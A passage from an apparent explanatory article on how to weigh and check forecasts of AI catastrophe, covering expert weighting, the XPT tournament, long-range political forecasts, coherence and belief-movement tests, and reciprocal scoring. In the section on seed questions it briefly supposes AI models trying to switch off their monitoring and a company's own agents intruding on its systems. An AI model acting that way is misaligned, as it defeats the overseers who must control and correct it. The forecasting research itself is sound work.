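| C | 45 to 55 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0% |

Expert C's intervals are by far the most informative, but eight of the ten answers lie outside them. C would get almost no weight even without the cut-off, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less.

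The analyst now uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the question of interest. Suppose the question is how many people AI accidents will kill in the next ten years, and A gives a 10% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, B gives 2% and C gives 0.1%. With weights of 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, the forecast is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%, compared with 4.0% if all three count equally.

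With only ten questions, the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Expert B passed with a calibration score of 0.10, but a perfectly calibrated expert would have four or more answers outside a 90% interval only 1.3% of the time. An analyst who used the simpler test of counting answers outside the interval, with the same cut-off, would have excluded B too, and the combined forecast would have been 10%.

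### Testing the weights on other questions

In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to check experts' intervals before trusting them. The performance-weighted forecast had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 32 of the 33 studies.

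That comparison makes the method look better than it is because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. In a fairer test, the analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about one time in 1,000.

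The advantage came from narrower intervals. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones, but only about three-quarters of the calibration score. That tradeoff would suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive for forecasting AI catastrophe, where the main worry is that a confident forecast assigns too little probability to the extreme outcome.

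*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes similar tests that other researchers have run on Cooke's database. Critics who left out one seed question at a time found much less benefit from the weights, but their procedure has its own bias. In the example above, B's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.27 if the analyst leaves out a question that B missed, and falls to 0.06 if the question is one that B got right. B therefore has the most influence on the questions that B missed. Holding back a larger group of questions reduces this bias but leaves fewer for setting the weights.

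Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also tested whether experts differ in lasting skill. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the members of a panel, so that each artificial "expert" was a mixture of real ones. If the real experts had differed only by luck, the shuffled panels would have varied as much in performance. They varied less, and the chance of such a difference arising from luck was between one in a million and one in a trillion, depending on the measure.

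This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at a set of questions from their own field. But experts in these studies typically answer the seed questions and the questions of interest in the same exercise, so the result provides little evidence about whether people who forecast 2025 benchmark scores well will also forecast outcomes at the end of the century well.

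### The tournament's near-zero correlation

The XPT gives more direct evidence, since the same people forecast both near-term AI progress and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median forecasts of risk by 2100. More accurate groups did not consistently give higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

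A correlation of zero among 169 people has a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, or −0.20 to 0.20 if only 100 of them answered the question. This is precise enough to limit what weighting by accuracy could do. For any set of weights,

weighted average − plain average = *r* × *v* × *σ*

where *r* is the correlation between weights and forecasts, *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecasts. Suppose the extinction estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the weights rise in step with accuracy, and *v* is 1. With a correlation of 0.15, weighting would then move an average estimate of 1% to about 1.4%, or to 0.7% if the correlation were negative. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster differ by a factor of nearly eight, so weights of this kind would not go far towards settling their dispute.

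We can't conclude that skill is unrelated to views about risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √*R*, where *R* is the correlation we would expect between participants' scores on these questions and on a similar set. If *R* is 0.3, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.15. Participants also seem to have differed little in skill, judging by the near tie between superforecasters and experts, which makes any relationship harder to find.

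Mixing subjects could also hide a relationship, since expecting fast progress improved accuracy on AI questions but reduced it on climate technology questions. An assessor who cares about AI might prefer to use only the AI questions, but very few would remain.

A more basic limit is that this correlation relates short-run accuracy to the *size* of the long-run estimate, whereas the assessor wants to know whether short-run accuracy goes with long-run *accuracy*. Suppose all the forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions put the chance of extinction at 1%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and half say 10%. The correlation between accuracy and estimate is then zero on a logarithmic scale. Yet if 1% is right, the accurate near-term forecasters are also the best long-range forecasters. It would therefore be worth checking whether the accurate forecasters agree with one another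 more closely than the others do. Agreement would only be suggestive, since they may have read the same arguments.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Few studies have followed forecasters for long enough to test long-range accuracy directly. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. The first round had 13 forecasters and the second had 34. The last 25-year questions resolved in 2022.

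The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with two baselines. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. "Base rate" gives every event a probability equal to the share of events that eventually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
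| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years, and beat the generalists at every horizon. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes also beat the baselines, but did no better than people who had never worked on the subject.

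These results count against the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead. They also suggest that expertise helps in some fields but not others. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the causes of secession do not. AI risk seems to involve both kinds of knowledge, since it depends on what machines can do and on how companies and governments behave.

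Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limitations. They picked slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a fair chance, their samples were small, and their crude scale had no options between 0% and 10%. The nuclear results also depend on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The evidence for accuracy beyond ten years is even weaker than the table suggests, because the forecasts are cumulative. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so someone who expected this in 1997 did well on the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions at once. India and Pakistan also acquired nuclear weapons within ten years of the 1988 forecasts, and North Korea's 2006 test came within ten years of the 1997 ones. The only country to acquire nuclear weapons more than ten years after a forecast was North Korea in the 1988 round, which had four specialists.

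Nuclear war is a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe. In 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within various periods.

| Period | Generalists | Proliferation specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record on this question as well as on proliferation. But someone who trusts them about the whole century for that reason will say 40% instead of 42%, because the two groups nearly agree about the long run. Weighting by accuracy would also change little in the XPT, where there were accurate forecasters on both sides.

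The specialists' lead on nuclear war is also fragile. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score than the generalists (0.85 versus 0.73). We can't tell from one peaceful period whether 5% was a better estimate than 13% or whether the specialists were lucky.

### Seed questions for AI risk

It should be easy to find enough AI questions for a seed set. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Cooke's method needs only about ten seed questions, but the same experts must answer both those and the questions about catastrophe.

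Finding seed questions that test the right knowledge is harder. Questions about benchmark scores mostly test skill at forecasting capabilities, but an estimate of extinction risk also depends on how AI systems behave when unobserved, how quickly developers notice a problem, and how governments respond. A seed set might therefore include questions about how many times in 200 test runs a given model tried to switch off its monitoring, how many days a company took to detect an intrusion by its own agents, or how many of 20 developers fixed a reported weakness within a month. The study of nuclear weapons and borders found that expertise helped with only one of them, so the analyst should score each subject separately before giving anyone a single weight.

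Companies and testing organisations have unpublished results and could ask outside experts to forecast them before publishing, so the assessor wouldn't have to wait years for answers. An expert who had seen the results, or who worked for the company, would have to skip those questions. The question set should also cover several models and developers, so that the questions are less correlated.

Even a good seed set would leave very small probabilities almost untested. Cooke's three percentiles test whether an expert can judge events with a 5% chance, and with ten questions, an average of only 0.5 answers would fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95th percentile. Forecasters in the XPT disagreed about whether the probability of extinction is nearer to 3% or 0.38%. An analyst could also ask for a 99th percentile, but would need about 100 seed questions to expect a single answer above it.

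The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will better test whether skill lasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with their accuracy over five to eight years. If the same people do well both times, it will be harder to attribute their records to luck or to a view that suited the early 2020s. The Institute will also check whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views on extinction.

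One of these questions could strongly favour the experts, but only if AI progress is fast. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A "yes" would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover surface temperatures, American spending on computer research and public health emergencies. Including them measures skill more broadly, but the result is perhaps less relevant to AI.

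An assessor who plans to use the 2030 results to weight long-range forecasts should decide now which questions will count, how to adjust for their difficulty and where to set the cut-off.

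## Checking forecasts for honesty and coherence before any outcome

An assessor who can't wait for the 2030 results can still check whether forecasters state what they believe and whether their forecasts contradict one another. Honesty is part of what Murphy called consistency, the match between a forecaster's belief and her stated forecast. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the assessor has to ask what might lead her to state a number that differs from it.

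### Reasons to misstate a belief

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but the reward is tiny when the risk is small and distant. Suppose an organiser promises to pay a forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) in 75 years. If she believes the chance of extinction is 3% but states 0.38%, her expected payment falls by $1,000 × (0.03 − 0.0038)², or 69 cents. At 3% interest, that is worth about 7 cents today, and a little embarrassment in front of colleagues would outweigh it. In 2022, Karger and colleagues described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow.

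The 7-cent figure also holds only if she can collect her money whatever happens. If she can collect only when humanity survives, her best answer is 0% whatever she believes. A loan would avoid this problem by giving the worried person her money first. She borrows $100 now and repays it with interest in 75 years if humanity survives. If she believes the chance of extinction is 3% and cares only about her expected gain, she will accept a repayment up to 3.1% larger than on an ordinary loan. Someone who believes the chance is 0.38% will accept a repayment up to 0.4% larger. Spread over 75 years, their interest rates differ by less than 0.04 percentage points a year, so in practice one could learn very little about anyone's belief from the terms of such a loan.

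Prizes for the best score can reward dishonesty even when the outcome comes quickly. Suppose 100 people all believe there is a 3% chance of a deadly accident at an AI company this year, and the organiser gives one prize for the best Brier score, drawing lots if there is a tie. If everyone states 3%, each has a 1% chance of the prize. Someone who states 2% instead will win outright unless the accident happens, so her chance rises to 97%. If the others reason the same way, they will undercut one another until everyone states 0%. Then someone who states 1% will win outright if the accident happens, so her chance is 3% instead of 1%. The organiser could therefore receive many zeros and a few higher figures from 100 people who all believe 3%.

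Reputation can matter more to forecasters than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says US intelligence agencies left crowd forecasts out of their reports partly because a bad forecast could make someone look bad, while people might forget a good one. With these incentives, the safest forecast is whatever colleagues already believe, which may be a high AI risk in one workplace and a low one in another.

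Forecasters can also misjudge what others believe. In the 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If any of them adjusted their answers to fit in, their forecasts would still have been higher than other people's, but the finding doesn't show that anyone did this. An organiser could test whether forecasters adjust their answers to fit in by having a random half answer anonymously and the rest under their own names. With 40 people in each half, and estimates that typically vary by a factor of ten, the two halves would have to differ nearly threefold before we could rule out chance.

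People also round small numbers. On four of the XPT's extinction questions, between 3% and 6% of the answers were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters. These people probably meant "negligible" rather than "impossible", but under the log score a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Other people round up. If ten people believe 0.01% and three of them write 1%, the median will still be 0.01%, but the mean will be 0.31%. A median is safer than a mean when an assessor suspects rounding, though it won't help if most people round the same way.

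### Percentages and odds

Estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows the median answers.

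| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People who answer in percentages may rarely think of anything below 1%, while people who have just read about lightning and presidents may start from the numbers in those examples. The Institute could separate the effects by showing the examples to a random half of the people using each format.

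AI's share of the total risk changed little, with the AI median at 40% of the median for all causes when people used percentages and 50% when they used odds. People may therefore have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the risk without having a stable view of the total. If so, their answers are better evidence about the relative size of risks than about their absolute size.

AI experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format, because many experts had already settled on an estimate and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a far smaller effect would matter, since the experts' 3% is only about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. An assessor could ask the same experts in both formats, a few weeks apart. If someone answers 3% the first time and "1 in 5,000" the second, publishing either number alone would be misleading.

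### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Coherence is separate from Murphy's consistency, because a forecaster can sincerely report beliefs that contradict one another, or report coherent forecasts that she doesn't believe.

Suppose a forecaster gives these answers, where an AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity:

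| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 60% |
| No AGI by 2040 | 45% |
| AI catastrophe by 2060 | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 4% |
| AGI by 2040 and AI catastrophe by 2100 | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if there is AGI by 2040 | 10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if there is no AGI by 2040 | 1% |

No single answer looks absurd, but together they break four rules. The last of these is the law of total probability. If *A* is the catastrophe by 2100 and *B* is AGI by 2040, then

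P(*A*) = P(*A*|*B*) P(*B*) + P(*A*|not *B*) P(not *B*)

| Rule | Her forecasts | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% + 45% = 105% | 5 points |
| A later deadline can't lower the probability | 5% by 2060, 4% by 2100 | 1 point |
| Two events together can't be likelier than either alone | 6% for both, 4% for the catastrophe | 2 points |
| Law of total probability | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%, but she stated 4% | 2.4 points |

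A trader could profit from the last miss without knowing anything about AI. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell $1 tickets at her stated probabilities. The trader buys a ticket on the catastrophe from her for 4 cents. He then sells her two tickets on the same catastrophe, one for 10 cents that is refunded if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, and one for 1 cent that is refunded if it does. He is now 6 cents up if AGI arrives by 2040 and 3 cents down if it doesn't, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Finally, he sells her, for 5.4 cents, a ticket that pays 9 cents if AGI arrives by 2040. This leaves him 2.4 cents up in every case, which is the size of her miss.

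The rule doesn't determine which of her forecasts should change. She could raise her forecast of catastrophe to 6.4%, or keep it at 4% and lower her forecast conditional on AGI from 10% to 6%. The assessor should show her the conflict and ask which forecast she trusts least.

Comparing forecasts for different deadlines can also reveal rounding. Someone who puts the risk at 1% in each of the next 75 years, given survival until then, implies a risk of 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%, over the whole period. If she also says 3% by 2100, she has probably rounded a much smaller yearly risk up to 1%.

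Forecasts can look inconsistent and still be coherent. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they also gave a 30% chance to a cluster of bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of half the population. If both figures covered the same outcomes, the sceptics' average yearly risk would have to be about 24 times higher after 2100 than before. The rules of probability allow such a rise, and differences in definition may explain part of it. The assessor can still ask the sceptics what they expect to change after 2100.

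These checks work on one person's forecasts but can mislead when applied to a group's medians. Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance of extinction from AI and from all other causes. One says 2% and 0%, another says 0% and 2%, and the third says 0.1% and 0.1%. Each gives the sum of the two as the total chance of extinction, so all three are coherent, with totals of 2%, 2% and 0.2%. But the group medians are 0.1% for AI, 0.1% for other causes and 2% for the total, so the parts add up to only a tenth of the total.

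### Coherence and accuracy in language models

Checking coherence would be more useful if coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, where they call coherence "consistency".

The study used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Most questions based on a news story would have resolved "yes", so the model writing them changed some of the names and other details to produce more "no" answers. GPT-4o then turned the questions into logically related sets, such as a question and its opposite, or two questions and their "both" and "either" combinations. A further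 language model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure.

Paleka and colleagues gave most of the forecasters 5,000 of these sets, covering ten rules, and asked each question separately. They measured violations as arbitrage, the sure profit available to a trader. In their version, a trader who moves a forecast from *f* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)] if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If a forecaster gives *f* to an event and *g* to its opposite, this comes to

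−2 ln[√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*)]

A set of forecasts fails if the result is at least 0.01, which is about what a forecaster gets for stating 50% and 60%. The 60% and 45% in the example above give 0.0026 and pass. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits forecasts of catastrophe. If someone gives 3% to extinction and 99.9% to survival, the two exceed 100% by only 2.9 points instead of 5, but the result is 0.020 and the set fails.

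The table shows how strongly the average violation correlated with the Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
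| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of violations, based on how far the forecasts differ from what random sampling would produce, gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The check on conditional probabilities had a high correlation on both sets of questions, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The simple check that an event and its opposite add up to 100% had a correlation in the wrong direction on the news questions.

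Only 12 forecasters are plotted for the news questions, and several were the same model with different prompts. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models may simply be better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU exam questions correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table.

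When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage, the forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more coherent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks.

There is good reason to doubt that these correlations apply to people forecasting AI risk. The models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so their coherence had to come from how they judged the events. A person who can see all her answers can notice that 60% and 45% don't add up to 100% and correct them without learning anything about AI. The models also differed widely in general ability, whereas the XPT's experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the questions that have resolved. If general ability produces much of the correlation, the correlation will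 be weaker among people of similar ability. And the models' questions resolved within months, so they can't show whether coherence correlates with accuracy on events that would happen only once, if at all.

Paleka and colleagues suggest that the relationship may extend to longer horizons, and they have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. To test people in a comparable way, an organiser could ask related questions weeks apart, or ask a random half of the panel for the probability that an event will happen and the other half for the probability that it won't. Splitting the panel prevents anyone from using arithmetic to make the two answers match, but it tests only the panel as a whole.

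### Checking how forecasts change

An assessor can also examine how someone revises a forecast. A rational forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, because if she expected to be more worried next month, she should be more worried now. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this principle into a test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

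The proof takes one line. If a forecast goes from *p* to *p*′, then

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

A rational forecaster's next forecast equals her present one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. She starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, she moves straight to 0%, for total movement of 1/16. These cases are equally likely, so her movement averages 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

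Here is an invented series of forecasts that an AI system will pass a named test by December:

| Month | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | | 0.2100 |
| February | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| March | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| April | 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| May | 40% | 0.0400 | 0.2400 |

The forecaster changed her forecast every month, for a total movement of 0.165, but her uncertainty rose by 0.03. She therefore moved 0.195 more than a rational forecaster would on average. A colleague who went from 30% to 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% would have 0.0775 of movement and a 0.0825 fall in uncertainty, which are almost equal.

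We can't conclude from five forecasts that the first person is irrational, because the news may really have alternated. Augenblick and Rabin derive limits on how much a rational person is likely to move over the whole life of a question. A rational person who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of movement above about 2.5, which would take about 60 swings of 20 points. An assessor therefore needs many series. Showing from one series that somebody moves too little is even harder, because a forecast that an event will happen by a deadline should usually drift down in small steps as the deadline approaches and nothing happens, and those steps add up to very little movement.

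Augenblick and Rabin had enough data for a clear result. In 593,218 geopolitical forecasts, made by 3,408 people on 291 events from 2011 to 2014, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event also tended to do so on others. The 20% figure includes a last step to the known outcome. Without that step, the excess was about 32%, so the test can find a fault before any outcome is known.

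*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Forecasters of AI progress see a steady flow of product launches and benchmark scores, most of which are weak evidence about risk in 2100. We would therefore expect their forecasts to move too much from week to week, and perhaps too little after a real breakthrough. Over a long series of forecasts, these errors could partly cancel out, so an assessor should look separately at the periods after major events.

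The test has little power for extinction forecasts because they move so little in absolute terms. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement across all the series is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 3% has an expected movement of only 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029 over its life, so the assessor would need about 100 independent series, all followed to their outcomes. For forecasts that start at 0.38%, the assessor would need nearly 800. The test is more practical for milestone questions with probabilities nearer 50%, if a panel such as LEAP repeats them monthly.

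The movement test also can't detect a forecaster who ignores evidence. If her forecast never changes, her movement and her fall in uncertainty are both zero, so she passes. The XPT's participants, who hardly changed their views in four months of debate, would also pass. Karger and colleagues say this lack of change would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future.

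### Coherent forecasters who differ a hundredfold

Passing all these checks says very little about whether the level of a forecast is right. Suppose Clara and David make the following forecasts:

| Event | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if there is AGI by 2040 | 20% | 0.2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if there is no AGI by 2040 | 2% | 0.02% |
| AGI by 2040 and AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 0.1% |
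| AI catastrophe by 2060 | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 11% | 0.11% |
| No AI catastrophe by 2100 | 89% | 99.89% |

Both sets are coherent. We can turn Clara's forecasts into David's by dividing every probability of catastrophe by 100 and recalculating the chance that none happens. The rules constrain how the forecasts relate to one another, and the forecasts still satisfy those rules after the division. An assessor who found an error in either set could ask for a correction, but correcting it would not show whether the true risk is nearer to 11% or 0.11%.

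Clara and David can also pass the movement test. Suppose a new report on AI deception comes out, and both think such a report is twice as likely in a world where a catastrophe is coming as in one where it isn't. Both should then double their odds, which moves Clara from 11% to about 20% and David from 0.11% to 0.22%. Both have updated correctly, but their forecasts still differ by a factor of 90.

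## Scoring forecasters against one another

Nobody will know before 2100 whether Clara or David was nearer the truth, but an assessor can compare both with other forecasters today. Several scoring methods build a substitute for the missing outcome from other people's forecasts, then score each forecaster against it. The organiser can therefore pay people within days, however distant the event. But forecasters score well by getting close to the substitute, so these methods reward accuracy only if the substitute is close to the truth.

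### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If she states *f* and that median is *M*, her prize is

prize = *A* − *B*(*f* − *M*)²

where the organiser chooses *A* and *B*.

Karger and colleagues argue that scoring forecasters against one another can reward honest work, even though it seems to reward guessing what others think. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing alone. But suppose Anna always does the serious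 modelling, the others know that someone in the group does, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same figure. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too.

A more general version of the argument gives a forecaster two motives. She cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about the prize, with weight *π*. Her best forecast is

*f* = [*α* × (her estimate of the truth) + *π* × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (*α* + *π*)

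If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess of the others' average, so she should state it unless she thinks the others are biased. Suppose she believes the chance of a catastrophe is 3%, expects the others to average 0.5%, and cares three times as much about winning the prize for matching that average as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (3% + 3 × 0.5%)/4, or about 1.1%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort, but here a larger prize would move her forecast further from her belief.

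Proponents of scoring forecasters against one another argue that a forecaster has little reason to expect a panel of people with good records to be biased. That is reasonable for elections and oil prices, on which such people have been tested many times, but less reasonable for extinction.

Private information causes a similar problem. An employee of an AI company who has seen alarming unpublished test results will ignore them if she thinks the other team hasn't seen them. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. For a well-kept company secret, each person's chance might be 0.1%, and the team would miss it 95% of the time.

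People can also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. The organiser can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous and using more than two of them. Coordination is a real danger in related methods that reward matching reports. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played such a game repeatedly. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

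### Testing it on oil prices and Covid-19

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about Covid-19, oil and share prices, temperatures and earthquakes, all of which would resolve within four weeks. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Each person gave five percentiles for every question.

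Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores each won $100. In another, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes were awarded by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the questions separately. The table gives each group's median error, standardised so that the control group's average is 0 and lower values are better.

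| Group | People | Error of middle forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Rewarding forecasters by either reciprocal scoring or the Brier score improved their accuracy. On the middle forecast, the main measure, the two methods did about equally well. Across all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did worse, and a gap that large would arise by chance only 3% of the time. That matters for catastrophe forecasts, which concern the extremes of a distribution.

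The near tie on the main measure is also imprecise. Given the standard errors, the true difference between the two methods could be as large as 0.15, which is most of the 0.18 that reciprocal scoring gained over the lottery.

Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel they had reason to think was better than they were, rather than predicting one another. This is closer to the proxy scoring described below. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes. For a forecast of extinction by 2100, neither team has an outcome to be scored against.

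In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that no outcome could settle. Two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, then predicted them again under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The difference between the two forecasts was the policy's estimated effect. No one can observe the same year both with and without a mask mandate, so the organisers paid each forecaster for closeness to the other team's median.

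For 2020, the median estimate was that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save 48,000 lives. The median estimates were 27,500 for the stay-at-home order alone, 20,750 for the mask mandate alone, and zero for a $20 billion vaccine prize. The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Two skilled teams could agree because both were right, or because both had read the same models and news. The rankings can be partly checked against later research, which supports the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was stricter than those in the studies.

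In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Some had expected the other team to be biased. Others had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it inaccurate. These departures are small, but the teams had plenty of data on Covid-19, and people with less data might copy each other more.

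### Correcting for an unreliable judge

Sometimes an assessor has a substitute outcome that is often wrong, but knows how often. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for the errors. Suppose a judge rules on whether each of many AI companies had a serious security failure last year. The judge misses a share *m* of the real failures and raises a false alarm in a share *a* of the other cases. Let *S*₁ be the score that a forecaster would earn if the failure happened and *S*₀ the score if it didn't. Her corrected score is

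if the judge rules "yes": [(1 − *a*)*S*₁ − *mS*₀] / (1 − *a* − *m*)

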